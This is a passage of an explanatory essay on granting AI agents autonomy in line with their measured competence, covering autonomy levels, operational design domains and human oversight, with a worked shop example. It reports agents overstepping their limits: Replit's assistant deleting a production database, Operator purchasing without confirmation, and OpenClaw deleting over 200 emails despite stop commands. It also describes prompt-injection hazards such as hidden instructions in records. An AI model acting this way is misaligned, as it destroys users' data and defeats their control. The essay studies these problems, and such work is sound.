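# Matching the autonomy granted to AI agents to their demonstrated competence

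## What it means to match an agent's autonomy to its competence

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Whoever deploys one has to decide what it may do alone, when it must ask first and what it may not touch. One principle is to give an agent more freedom only as it shows it can use that freedom well, much as hospitals do when they train doctors. This principle rests on assumptions about what people can measure, predict and enforce, and some of these are weaker than they seem.

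Take a shop that hands its office work to an agent. The agent answers customers' email, issues refunds and pays suppliers. A wrong refund costs the shop £40 and a wrong supplier payment costs £5,000. The agent gets 1% of its actions wrong, and a human check of one action costs 50 pence. (These are invented numbers, and a real agent would hardly have the same error rate in all three jobs.)

### Capability, competence and autonomy

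The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading AI companies. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. OpenAI's definition is awkward here because it assumes independence, and the shop has to decide how independent to make the agent. It is cleaner to count anything that acts through tools as an agent and to treat its independence separately.

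Autonomy is the extent to which the people who build or deploy an agent let it act without human involvement. This is close to the definition in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which treats autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's ability. A developer can give a model that tops the benchmarks hardly any autonomy by making it consult its user before every action, or give a weak agent a great deal by leaving it alone with a simple, well-bounded job. The extreme case is the thermostat, which runs the heating with nobody watching but can do nothing else, an example from *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013).

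"Ability" can also mean either capability or competence. Capability is what an agent can do at its best, as benchmarks measure it, while competence is how reliably it does a given kind of task correctly under given conditions. The more capable of two agents can be the less competent one. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 programming tasks written by practising engineers. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 of the tasks at least once, against 36 for GPT-6 Astra, but Astra solved 15 on all five runs and Opus only 9. An engineer who plans to pick the best of several attempts would want Opus, but one who plans to use the first attempt has more reason to want Astra. That engineer still wouldn't have much reason to trust either model on tasks like these, which were chosen for being hard.

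Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the general point that a highly capable system can be unreliable, while a less capable one can be very reliable within its operating range. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their assessment of reliability covers more than the success rate. An agent that always fails on the same kind of refund is easier to manage than one that fails equally often at random, because the shop can keep that kind of refund away from it.

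Measuring an agent's competence while people are still correcting its work can make it look more competent than it is. Suppose an agent gets 1% of refunds wrong and a clerk catches half of those errors. The shop's books will show an error rate of 0.5%, but the rate will rise to 1% when the shop moves the clerk elsewhere. The central practical lesson of *Minimal Oversight* (2026) is to measure the delegate's performance before correction separately from the whole system's performance after correction.

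### What a grant consists of

"How much autonomy" suggests a single dial. The shop in fact has four things to set, and together they make up its autonomy grant.

The autonomy level sets the human's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives a scale of five roles, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The operational design domain, a term from automated driving, states the conditions under which the agent may work, such as only handling refunds on orders under £100 from the past month. Permissions are technically enforced rules on which tools, data and accounts the agent can reach, so the shop can give it access to the refund system without giving it the bank login. A confirmation gate holds an action until a person or an automated reviewer approves it.

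An instruction to the agent is none of these. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case of Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The assistant evidently had enough access to do so. The authorization scope, which is what a user has asked for and agreed to, is often narrower than what the permissions allow. An action outside that scope is overreach even when it does no damage.

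The settings can change independently. An agent that can call only a calculator may run unsupervised for months, with almost no reach and a very high level. The settings can also move in opposite directions at once. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, treats an agent's authority as having many dimensions and notes that two grants of authority may not be comparable. If the shop raises the refund limit to £200 but restricts refunds to returning customers, the agent gains autonomy in one respect and loses it in another, so the change can't be measured with a single number.

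### Two ways to get it wrong

Granting too much autonomy causes accidents. The classic examples come from ships and aircraft. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. More recent cases involve AI agents. Besides the deleted database, Rabanser and colleagues mention a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without its user's confirmation.

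Granting an agent too little autonomy is harder to notice than granting it too much, because nobody investigates work that an agent could have done. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of NASA's early Mars rovers, which could do more on their own than NASA let them do. Instead, a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them. Bradshaw and colleagues class this as under-reliance, which is perhaps a little harsh, because with one rover and no way to repair it, the close supervision may have been worth the staff it required.

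The shop's figures show how the same agent can need checking in one job but not in another. An unchecked refund loses the shop 1% of £40, or 40 pence, on average. A check costs 50 pence, so checking every refund wastes money even if the checker never misses a mistake. An unchecked supplier payment loses £50 on average, a hundred times the cost of a check. So the shop should let refunds through and hold payments for checking. These decisions depend on the agent's competence, measured by its error rate. With a perfect checker, checking refunds saves money only while the agent gets more than 1.25% of them wrong. Checking payments saves money until the error rate falls below 0.01%, or one wrong payment in 10,000. The shop could also keep a job away from the agent altogether. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that in high-consequence work the cost of monitoring an AI may make a human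 the cheaper delegate.

A check probably costs more than fifty pence, because attention runs out, and people who are asked too often can end up granting an agent too much autonomy. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, and at one customer, Gusto, prompt fatigue was pushing engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely.

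### Where the idea comes from

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Around the Second World War, human factors researchers began to work out systematically which functions to give to people and which to machines. The answer depended on the task and the situation, so later schemes shifted work between the two as conditions changed. In robotics this became adjustable autonomy, in which a system changes its level of autonomy while it carries out a plan, often by tightening or relaxing the limits on what it may do alone. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) count two decades of such work before their own paper, *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, in which a robot learns how much it can handle from people's approvals and overrides.

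In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the two errors their usual names, calling overreliance on automation misuse and neglect of it disuse. Lee and See tied both errors to calibration, an older idea that a person's trust should match what the automation can do. In their account, too much trust leads to misuse and too little leads to disuse. Granting autonomy, however, is a decision rather than an attitude like trust. Bradshaw and colleagues come closest to the principle in its present form. They split autonomy into self-sufficiency, which is roughly competence, and self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control, and advise designers to raise the two together.

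Medicine has perhaps the most developed practice of matching autonomy to competence. In 2005 the medical educator ten Cate proposed entrustable professional activities, which are tasks that a supervisor hands over once the trainee has shown the competence to do them unsupervised (*Developing a Competency-Based Learning and Assessment System for Residency Training*). The usual scale, described in *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training*, has five steps, from watching only, through closer and then looser supervision, to supervising junior colleagues. The decision depends on the task and the patient as well as the trainee. In an example from *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees*, a supervisor considers letting a student take a history alone from a 29-year-old with a cough, then has to reconsider when the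 patient is a 49-year-old who also has chest pain.

In medical training, too, giving a resident too much autonomy puts patients at risk and giving too little impedes learning, according to *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine*. *Entrustable professional activities versus competencies and skills* describes trainees who stay under supervision because the rules require it, even though their supervisors judge them ready to work without it.

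*Generative Language Models in Medical Education* proposes to treat AI systems the same way, arguing that a model may pass examination questions and still fail on local protocols or an ambiguous patient story. The analogy is good, but it has gaps. A resident who gets too little practice becomes a worse doctor, whereas holding back an agent that does not learn on the job means only that the work it would have done goes undone. A supplier can also replace an agent with a new version without warning, which does not happen with a resident.

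Some users seem to apply a version of the principle on their own. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of how people use its coding agent. Users stop approving each step as they gain experience and let the agent run for longer, but they interrupt it more often when something looks odd.

### The argument and its weak points

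Put as an argument, the principle needs five premises:

1. An agent's mistakes do more harm when nobody can stop them.
2. Human involvement prevents some of that harm.
3. People can measure an agent's competence before they widen its grant.
4. The competence an agent has shown so far predicts how it will perform under the wider grant.
5. The people who set the limits of a grant can enforce them.

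If all five hold, the shop should widen the agent's autonomy as far as its measured competence supports and no further. The reason to widen it at all is what the shop loses by granting too little, which the list doesn't cover.

The first premise looks solid. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* notes that small errors compound over many steps when no user intervenes. It also allows for exceptions, such as a closed test environment that contains mistakes, or material so complex that a person who steps in makes things worse.

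Measuring competence in advance is hard, but more effort may solve most of the problem. Basich and colleagues warn that initial testing can make a system look more competent than it is. Benchmarks can also be flawed. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that OpenAI audited 138 problems from a leading programming benchmark and found material faults in the tests or wording of 59.4% of them. The shop's task is easier than a benchmark maker's, since a clerk can check a few months of the agent's refunds and count the mistakes.

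The second premise is true as written but may be too weak to support the conclusion. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and people protecting their own code might do better than paid testers. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they look carefully when a question seems worth the effort. Even a 13.6% catch rate would justify checking supplier payments, since each 50-pence check would save £6.80 on average, but human checks may achieve little when less is at stake.

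Enforcement also fails when people loosen the limits themselves. In Anthropic's figures, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. Shajari describes a timing problem in which an agent gets approval for a trade, but new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit while the trade waits in a queue. Software that treats everything in the queue as approved will then carry out an order that the current limit forbids. Some requirements can't be enforced at all, because nobody can reliably observe whether the agent meets them.

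The fourth premise, that past performance carries over to a wider grant, looks weakest of all. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, took 618 tasks in a simulated set of nine apps and rebuilt the surroundings while leaving the instruction and the correct result alone. They planted four everyday hazards:

- a message from someone other than the user, asking for a change to the task
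- an instruction hidden in a record the agent has to read
- a prompt to alter something in an app the task does not involve
- an error that leaves it unclear whether an action went through

Across 16 models, the average pass rate fell from 69.5% in the clean version to 31.3% with all the hazards present. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. Of the 13 models that had four tries at each task, 12 did worse with the hazards, even counting the best of their four tries, than they did on a single try without them.

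For the strongest models, the most damaging hazard was a message from someone else, and the shop should worry about that one too. An email claiming that a supplier's bank details have changed is a common way to steal a payment, and a thousand correct refunds would not have tested the agent against it. The experiment planted every hazard in one task, which makes it harsher than most working days. It also changed the agent's surroundings, not the autonomy it was granted, but the two tend to change together. For example, an agent that starts paying suppliers also starts reading their email.

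## Levels of autonomy and the human's role at each

The level is the part of an autonomy grant that defines the human's role. It determines who plans the work, when the agent has to stop for a person, and what that person can do about work in progress, but it leaves nearly everything else open. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, illustrates this by taking one agent through all five of its levels. The model, the tools, the computer and the user's request (help with understanding what generative AI has done to the US economy) stay the same, and only the user's role changes. The level alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent can access the bank account or whether it does its job well.

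### Five roles for the shop's owner

Suppose the job is paying the month's supplier invoices. At level 1, the owner is an operator, who decides which invoices to pay and in what order. The agent looks up a due date or fills in a form when asked, and the owner must approve any payment it suggests. This level suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, and people who want to learn the job themselves.

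At level 2, the owner is a collaborator who shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, and the owner edits it, handles the disputed invoices and leaves the routine ones to the agent. They work in parallel, and the owner can take over any of the agent's work at any time.

At level 3 the owner becomes a consultant and mostly answers questions. The agent plans and makes the payments but asks which suppliers can wait and how to treat a late delivery. The owner can pause it or send work back, but may not be able to take over directly. Much then depends on whether the agent asks at the right moments.

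At level 4 the human is an approver, and the agent contacts them only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. At level 3 the agent asks how the owner would like to treat the late delivery, whereas at level 4 it has already decided to withhold 10% and asks only for a yes or no. Somebody has to decide which actions count as consequential, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* leaves open how an agent could recognise them reliably.

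At level 5 the owner is an observer, who can only read the log of the agent's payments and switch the agent off.

These levels describe how developers intend an agent to work, though it may not always behave that way. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* classes OpenAI's Operator as a level 2 agent, but Operator made a purchase without its user's confirmation, so the user was at best an observer for that purchase.

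### What other scales measure

Long before language models, the human factors researchers Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a similar scale with ten levels of automation, summarised in slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems. At the first level, the human does the whole task. The computer then offers options, then recommends one, and at the fourth level selects an action that the human may or may not perform. Higher up, the computer acts only with the human's approval, and at later levels it acts unless the human stops it in time. At the top, it acts and decides whether to tell anyone. Unlike the five roles, this scale separates what the human may decide from what the human is told.

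The best-known scale is the one for cars, from the standards body SAE International. It runs from 0 to 5 and is based on who drives and who must take over. Up to level 2, the human is the driver and has to watch the road, even while the car handles steering and speed. At level 3, the car drives, but the human must take over when the system alerts them. At level 4, nobody has to take over as long as the car stays within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for, because it can bring itself to a safe stop. At level 5, the car isn't limited to such a domain. The scale fits office work badly because a payment, unlike a moving car, can wait an hour for a human's answer.

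Lassiter and Bent describe Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's adaptation of the driving levels to AI agents. Its levels depend largely on how much of the work the system can do: a single task, a range of tasks, most tasks, all tasks in some circumstances, and finally all tasks without oversight. The scale is therefore partly a measure of capability. They also describe an OECD scale based only on whether the system needs approval to act and whether a person can stop it.

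Suppose the shop's agent prepares each supplier payment and waits for the owner to say yes. The scales place it like this:

| Scale | What changes from step to step | The payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Who chooses the action, who carries it out, what the human learns | 5 of 10 |
| SAE driving levels | Who drives, who must take over | No clear match |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How much of the work the AI does without oversight | About 3 of 5, if it does most of the office work |
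| OECD | Whether a person must approve or can stop the action | "Low", the second of four steps |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | The user's role | 4 of 5 |

The same arrangement is "low" on one scale and one step from the top on another, so a contract for a "level 4 agent" means little unless it names the scale. Scales can also use the same term for different roles. In another scale that Lassiter and Bent reproduce, from Morris and colleagues, the "consultant" is the AI, not the user.

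### Why one level per agent is too coarse

Based on the shop's figures, the owner should be something like an observer for refunds and an approver for supplier payments. Setting a single level of autonomy for the whole agent would not allow both.

A single job may need several levels of autonomy. To help decide which functions of a system to automate and how far, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The shop's agent could read every invoice and match it to an order unaided, then propose a payment and leave the owner to make it.

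The level of autonomy can also depend on the individual case. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, describe a public body whose agent sorts incoming documents, summarises them and emails each one to the responsible unit. The designers considered having an expert approve every email, but dropped the idea as the agent's classifier became more accurate. Now the agent sends a document on its own (level 5) when the classifier's confidence is above a threshold, and passes it to an expert (level 4) when it is below. This works only if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong. Safin and Balta give no error rates, so the example doesn't show how well the arrangement worked.

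What the level leaves out altogether is the agent's power to change things. Safin and Balta make this a second axis, which they call agency, again with five steps:

1. The agent works only on the text it receives.
2. It can use safe local tools, such as a form checker.
3. It can read outside sources but not alter them.
4. It can make changes that are cheap to undo, such as saving a draft.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments.

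Approval doesn't change how reversible an action is. A payment the owner approved is as hard to get back as one the agent made alone.

Safin and Balta argue that designers can't set autonomy and power separately, because an agent with more autonomy gets less human correction and should therefore have power only over what it can handle reliably by itself. An agent that scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal page has high autonomy and little power. One that updates official records, but only when an official triggers each step, has low autonomy and a lot of power. They consider both workable. The hardest agent to justify is one that runs a whole procurement process and writes to the authoritative record at every step. A stronger model widens the range of workable combinations, because its error rate may be low enough to drop an approval that a weaker model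 needed. Their chart illustrates the matching principle, but its curves are a sketch and aren't based on measurements.

Placing an action on the second axis takes judgement too. Safin and Balta count the public body's emails as reversible because the person who receives a misdirected document can notice and correct the mistake. That seems fair inside one organisation, but a shop that emails one customer's details to another can't undo the mistake this way. Both settings therefore apply to a kind of task rather than to the agent as a whole, so the shop can raise the agent's level for refunds and leave its level for payments unchanged.

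### Whether each step up adds risk

Risk does not necessarily rise evenly with the level number. The increase from level 4 to level 5 depends on how carefully the human approves the agent's actions at level 4. For the shop's payments, the expected loss would rise from zero to £50 a payment if the approver had been perfect, but would barely change if the approver had been careless. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes the same point about agents that can earn money, arguing that one that needs only a simple approval from its user is about as risky as one that needs none.

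There is old evidence that approvers and monitors do become careless, which human factors researchers call complacency. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults a simple flight simulation. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults. For some participants, the computer caught the same number in every block, 14 for half of them and 9 for the other half. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9. Everyone knew that the computer was fallible and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

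After the fourth block, participants with the alternating computer caught more than 80% of its misses, while those with the constant computer caught far fewer. The gap was not significant in the first ten minutes, but it was in each of the 11 blocks that followed. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without warning. The constant group improved but still performed worse than the alternating group.

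In this experiment, participants whose computer always caught 14 faults did not monitor it significantly better or worse than those whose computer always caught 9, though with groups this small, a real difference could have gone unnoticed. The computer's consistency seems to have dulled their attention more than its reliability did. This doesn't quite support the common view of complacency, that people watch a machine less carefully the better it performs. The researchers suspected that complacency would persist at 99% reliability, the level of the shop's agent.

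*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, which covers two experiments with 40 people, found that the decline began after about 20 minutes. It also found that people detected failures very well when watching the gauges was their only task, but few owners of small shops have only one task. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, experts become complacent as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate the problem.

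In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a defect that passed the automatic checks. The participants readily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence. One person interviewed before the experiment said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

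That result is a problem for the approver level, where the human's job is to catch mistakes that look fine, such as a payment to a plausible but wrong account. Software can flag a failed test or a bounced payment on its own.

A supervised level can be more dangerous than an unsupervised one if people rely on the supervision when they set the other limits. Suppose a shop owner checks an agent's payments and catches one bad payment in seven, close to the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command. Checking then cuts the expected loss by a seventh. But if the owner feels reassured by the checking and lets the agent handle invoices that are on average a sixth larger, the expected loss returns to what it was without checking. If the invoices are larger still, the shop can expect to lose more than it would have with the old invoices and no checking.

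Oversight may also decline in a slower and deeper way than through inattention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of agents erodes the skills that oversight needs. The paper builds on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it matters. For example, an owner who hasn't personally paid an invoice for a year may no longer recognize a wrong one. An approver has to judge each decision as an expert would, follow the agent's plan and remember what it has already done, but the usual descriptions of autonomy levels omit these demands.

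To improve oversight, Mitchell and colleagues want developers to slow the user down at a few well-chosen points and to design displays that help people keep track of what the agent is doing. They want employers to rotate supervisors, keep their skills in use and train them to notice fatigue. The 1992 experiment gives this approach some support, since a change in the computer's behaviour was enough to keep people alert. A shop might get a similar effect, without making its agent worse, by occasionally adding a fake invoice to the queue.

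It is hard to check that a human supervisor is paying attention. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* notes that some partly automated cars check by sensing force on the steering wheel, and that drivers defeat the sensor by placing an object on the wheel. Counting approval clicks would be about as poor a test of whether an AI agent's owner is paying attention.

Supervision does work in some settings. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), in 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs when they supervised an agent. This was largely because they were cautious, and they often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they also paid less attention to the rest of the page. The usual split screen divided their remaining attention between the agent's plan on one side and its actions on the other.

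How far any of this applies to a real office is uncertain. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled studies of AI oversight mostly use artificial tasks. Drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control, Jamieson and Skraaning found human factors models of little use in predicting performance, and they doubt that levels of automation help designers. If they are right, an approver's workload, skill and display may matter more than the agent's level of autonomy.

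### Whether anyone should build the top level

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) took a harder line a year earlier. It examines how increasing an agent's autonomy affects 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. It finds both benefits and risks for several of them, including efficiency and assistance to users, but only growing risk for safety, security and privacy. At the highest level of autonomy, it finds many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. Someone approving an agent's request often lacks such independent evidence.

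Their top level differs from the observer level, however, because their scale measures how much control the AI model has over what a program does. It runs from no control, through choosing which tools to use, to writing and running new code. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent that asks its user before every command could therefore be at or near the top of this scale but no higher than level 4 on the other. An unattended agent with only a calculator would be near the bottom of this scale but at level 5 on the other.

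Much of their argument depends on the words about constraints, because without them it would rule out ordinary coding agents, which routinely write and run new code. When those words are included, the objection is to agents that can get past the limits people set, which few people would defend building. The security argument fits this second reading. At the lower levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for instance, whereas an agent that writes its own code may open a breach nobody foresaw.

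*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* concedes that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but makes exceptions for closed environments and for work that people make worse by intervening. A closed environment justifies level 5 only as long as nothing gets out of it. The second exception would require someone to compare results with and without the user and show that intervention makes the specific task go worse.

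The shop's refunds suggest a third exception, for mistakes that cost less than the checks. Safin and Balta's document sorter is a similar case, since the people who receive its emails can correct its errors. But Safin and Balta's level 5 still lets the human intervene, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the observer only an off-switch. The shop saves its 50 pence by not requiring anyone to look at a refund, and it would save nothing more by preventing people from stopping one. Of the three exceptions, only the case where intervention makes things worse gives a reason to remove the human's ability to intervene.

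## Operational design domains for AI agents

Once the shop has settled the human's role for refunds, it still has to decide which refunds the agent may handle. The agent may get 1% wrong when customers write in English about small orders, and far more when they write in Hungarian about large ones. An error rate therefore means little without the conditions it applies to, such as language and order size. The shop writes these conditions into the agent's operational design domain, which defines the refunds the agent may handle.

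### Conditions, monitoring and fallback on the road

The standard definition comes from SAE International's J3016, which also contains the driving levels. A car's domain is the set of operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed its driving system. These can include limits on surroundings, place, time of day, traffic and roads. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) gives the example of a car that may drive only on motorways, only where pedestrians are prohibited, and only at up to 60 km/h. Each condition is either true or false at a given place and moment, so a computer can check it. The car is outside its domain as soon as one is false.

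ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a common list of conditions. The list covers fixed surroundings such as junctions and road edges, environmental conditions such as rainfall, light and network connection, and moving things such as other traffic.

ISO also distinguishes the operational design domain from the conditions the car will face. The target operational domain is the set of real conditions where people will use the car, and the current operational domain is the set of conditions around it at this moment. For example, a car designed for dry motorways may have to work in a region where it rains. ISO warns that in practice no definition of a design domain will cover everything in the target domain, so the car also needs to detect when it has left its design domain and respond safely.

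The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a fully automated vehicle to recognise the boundaries of its operational design domain, detect when a condition no longer holds and anticipate when it is about to leave. These conditions include rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and road category. At the boundary, the vehicle must warn its operator, if it has one, and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means slowing to a standstill in the safest possible place. It may set off again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. Cars that still have a driver can hand over the driving instead.

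A system also needs a rule for false alarms, when it only appears to have left its domain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which covers cars that park themselves, lets a car continue after a false alarm, such as a brief error in its location reading, as soon as it has confirmed that it is still inside its domain. It also requires the operating manual to include a process for assessing planned changes to the domain.

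The domain also limits what a manufacturer has to prove. A new UN regulation requires automated cars to drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, 2026), and the EU rules compare a car's risk with a human driver's only in situations within the domain. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to draw the domain narrowly. They also have some freedom in how they describe it. According to the law firm Sidley, a draft of the UN rules required them to describe geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users, but engineers still lack a shared format. For *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 people who work on automated driving. All of them accepted the SAE definition but complained that the format was not standardised. Most also wanted a description of a second zone, beyond the domain, where the system performs worse but is still safe.

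### From roads to runways and software

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, adopted almost the same definition but applied it to any machine-learning component, which may be only a small part of an aircraft. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, illustrate why this is difficult, using a system that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. Engineers can list limits on the aircraft's position, its speed and the weather, but the neural network receives only pixels. Engineers often use machine learning because they can't specify every acceptable input in advance. They can limit an image's brightness or contrast, but these limits may not correspond to the limits on the flight.

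Dario and colleagues recommend monitoring whether the stated conditions hold, whether inputs differ from the training data, and whether the model's internal state or output shows signs that it is about to be wrong. None of these checks can replace the others, because a model can fail on familiar inputs and succeed on unfamiliar ones. For example, an English email about a £30 order may meet every condition a shop has set for its agent and still confuse the agent.

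*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending operational design domains to AI systems. Its list of conditions includes the users, whose roles in such systems are often unclear. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to agents built on language models. They keep the usual conditions, such as physical surroundings, visibility and time of day, and add two that matter in institutions: who has authorised what, and social rules such as privacy.

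They also make the fallback more gradual. When conditions worsen, software outside the model can lower the agent's autonomy level, remove some of its tools or shorten the time it may work before the next checkpoint. In their example, a care-home robot has to visit three residents' rooms. The software blocks one visit because of a clinical procedure, and lets the robot use a dimly lit corridor only below a set speed. If conditions get bad enough, a person takes over or the robot stops. This is a proposal with a worked example, and they list several unsolved problems, including how to estimate the probabilities it relies on.

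In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) address a problem closer to the shop's. They propose that a bank should claim an agent is reliable only for a specified autonomy tier, domain, set of action types and set of controls. The claim no longer applies once the agent leaves that domain, and an agent that keeps operating outside it fails the test. The fallback depends on the tier. At the lower tiers, a person is already involved in each action. At the second-highest tier, the agent must ask for help, and Hsu and colleagues see the main risk in that handover. At the highest tier, the system must itself reach a defined and tested safe state.

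A claim that an agent can work unsupervised in a domain covers a particular deployment, including the model version, the connected tools and the accounts the agent can use. If the supplier of a shop's email agent replaces the model, the customers and their emails stay the same, but the evidence for the claim may no longer apply.

### A domain for the shop's refunds

Here is a domain the shop might write for refunds. The limits are invented, and a real shop would base its limits on the cases it had tested.

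| Condition | Inside the domain | How software checks it | What happens outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | English or French | Language detector | A clerk answers |
| Order | Under £100, placed in the past month | Order record | A clerk decides |
| Account | Private customer with no open dispute | Account record | A clerk decides |
| Tools | Mailbox, order records and refund system, in the versions tested | Comparison with a saved list | The agent does not start |
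| Volume | One conversation of up to 20 messages | Message count | The agent stops and a clerk takes over |
| Untrusted text | The customer's own message, with no links, attachments or forwarded mail | Sender and format checks | A clerk reads it |

Ordinary software can check the order, the account, the tools and the volume almost perfectly. A language detector is less reliable, especially with short messages, and a French thank-you at the end of an English email shouldn't stop the agent. It would be sensible to check again and carry on if the first reading was wrong, as the European rule for parking cars suggests.

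Untrusted text is harder to exclude because every customer's email comes from outside the shop, and the agent can't do its job without reading those emails. Software can detect an attachment, but it can't reliably tell whether a plain sentence is an honest complaint or an attempt to mislead the agent. The domain can therefore reduce how much risky text the agent reads, but it can't guarantee that the rest is safe.

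The fallback also needs more thought than it does in a car, because stopping at the wrong moment can cause the loss that the stop is meant to prevent. For example, an agent handling a refund sends the money, marks the order as refunded and emails the customer. If it stops after sending the money, the order still looks unrefunded, and a clerk may refund it again.

To avoid this, the shop can check every condition before any money moves, then let the agent complete all three steps. If something fails partway, the software should lock the order and give the clerk a record of what the agent did. The agent should return to that order only after the clerk clears it, much as a stopped car has to wait until the cause is gone. For longer jobs, such as reorganising a year of accounts, the shop would have to choose stopping points in advance, and there may not be many good ones.

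### The inbox that outgrew its test

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her main email inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that manages email and calendars. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks and had gained her trust on small tasks.

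Yue asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to." It deleted more than 200 emails, TechBriefly (2026) reports. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it "like I was defusing a bomb," as she wrote in a post quoted in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026). *Incident 1542* (AI Incident Database, 2026) records that she had repeatedly told the agent to stop.

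Yue blames the size of the real inbox. A language model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window fills up, OpenClaw compresses earlier text to make room. This compression, known as compaction, lost the instruction to wait. Yue called her reliance on the test inbox a "rookie mistake". Her explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted all the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and she wondered whether she had missed one.

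If Yue is right, the condition that mattered was the volume of text. The user, the agent and the kind of task had not changed, so a domain that listed only languages, accounts and tools would have allowed the agent to work on the real inbox. Software can easily measure the volume of text by counting messages or checking how full the context window is, but someone has to think of listing it first. Yue, a specialist in AI alignment, did not, so others who write domains for agents could miss such conditions too.

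The case also shows that the monitoring and the fallback have to be outside the model. Yue's rule was part of the text that the agent compressed, and a volume limit written in the same place could have been lost with it. Software outside the model would have kept the limit. The stop commands also failed, although the agent could have stopped safely by leaving the remaining emails alone. Yue stopped it only by shutting down its processes on the host computer.

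### Whether open-ended language can have a boundary

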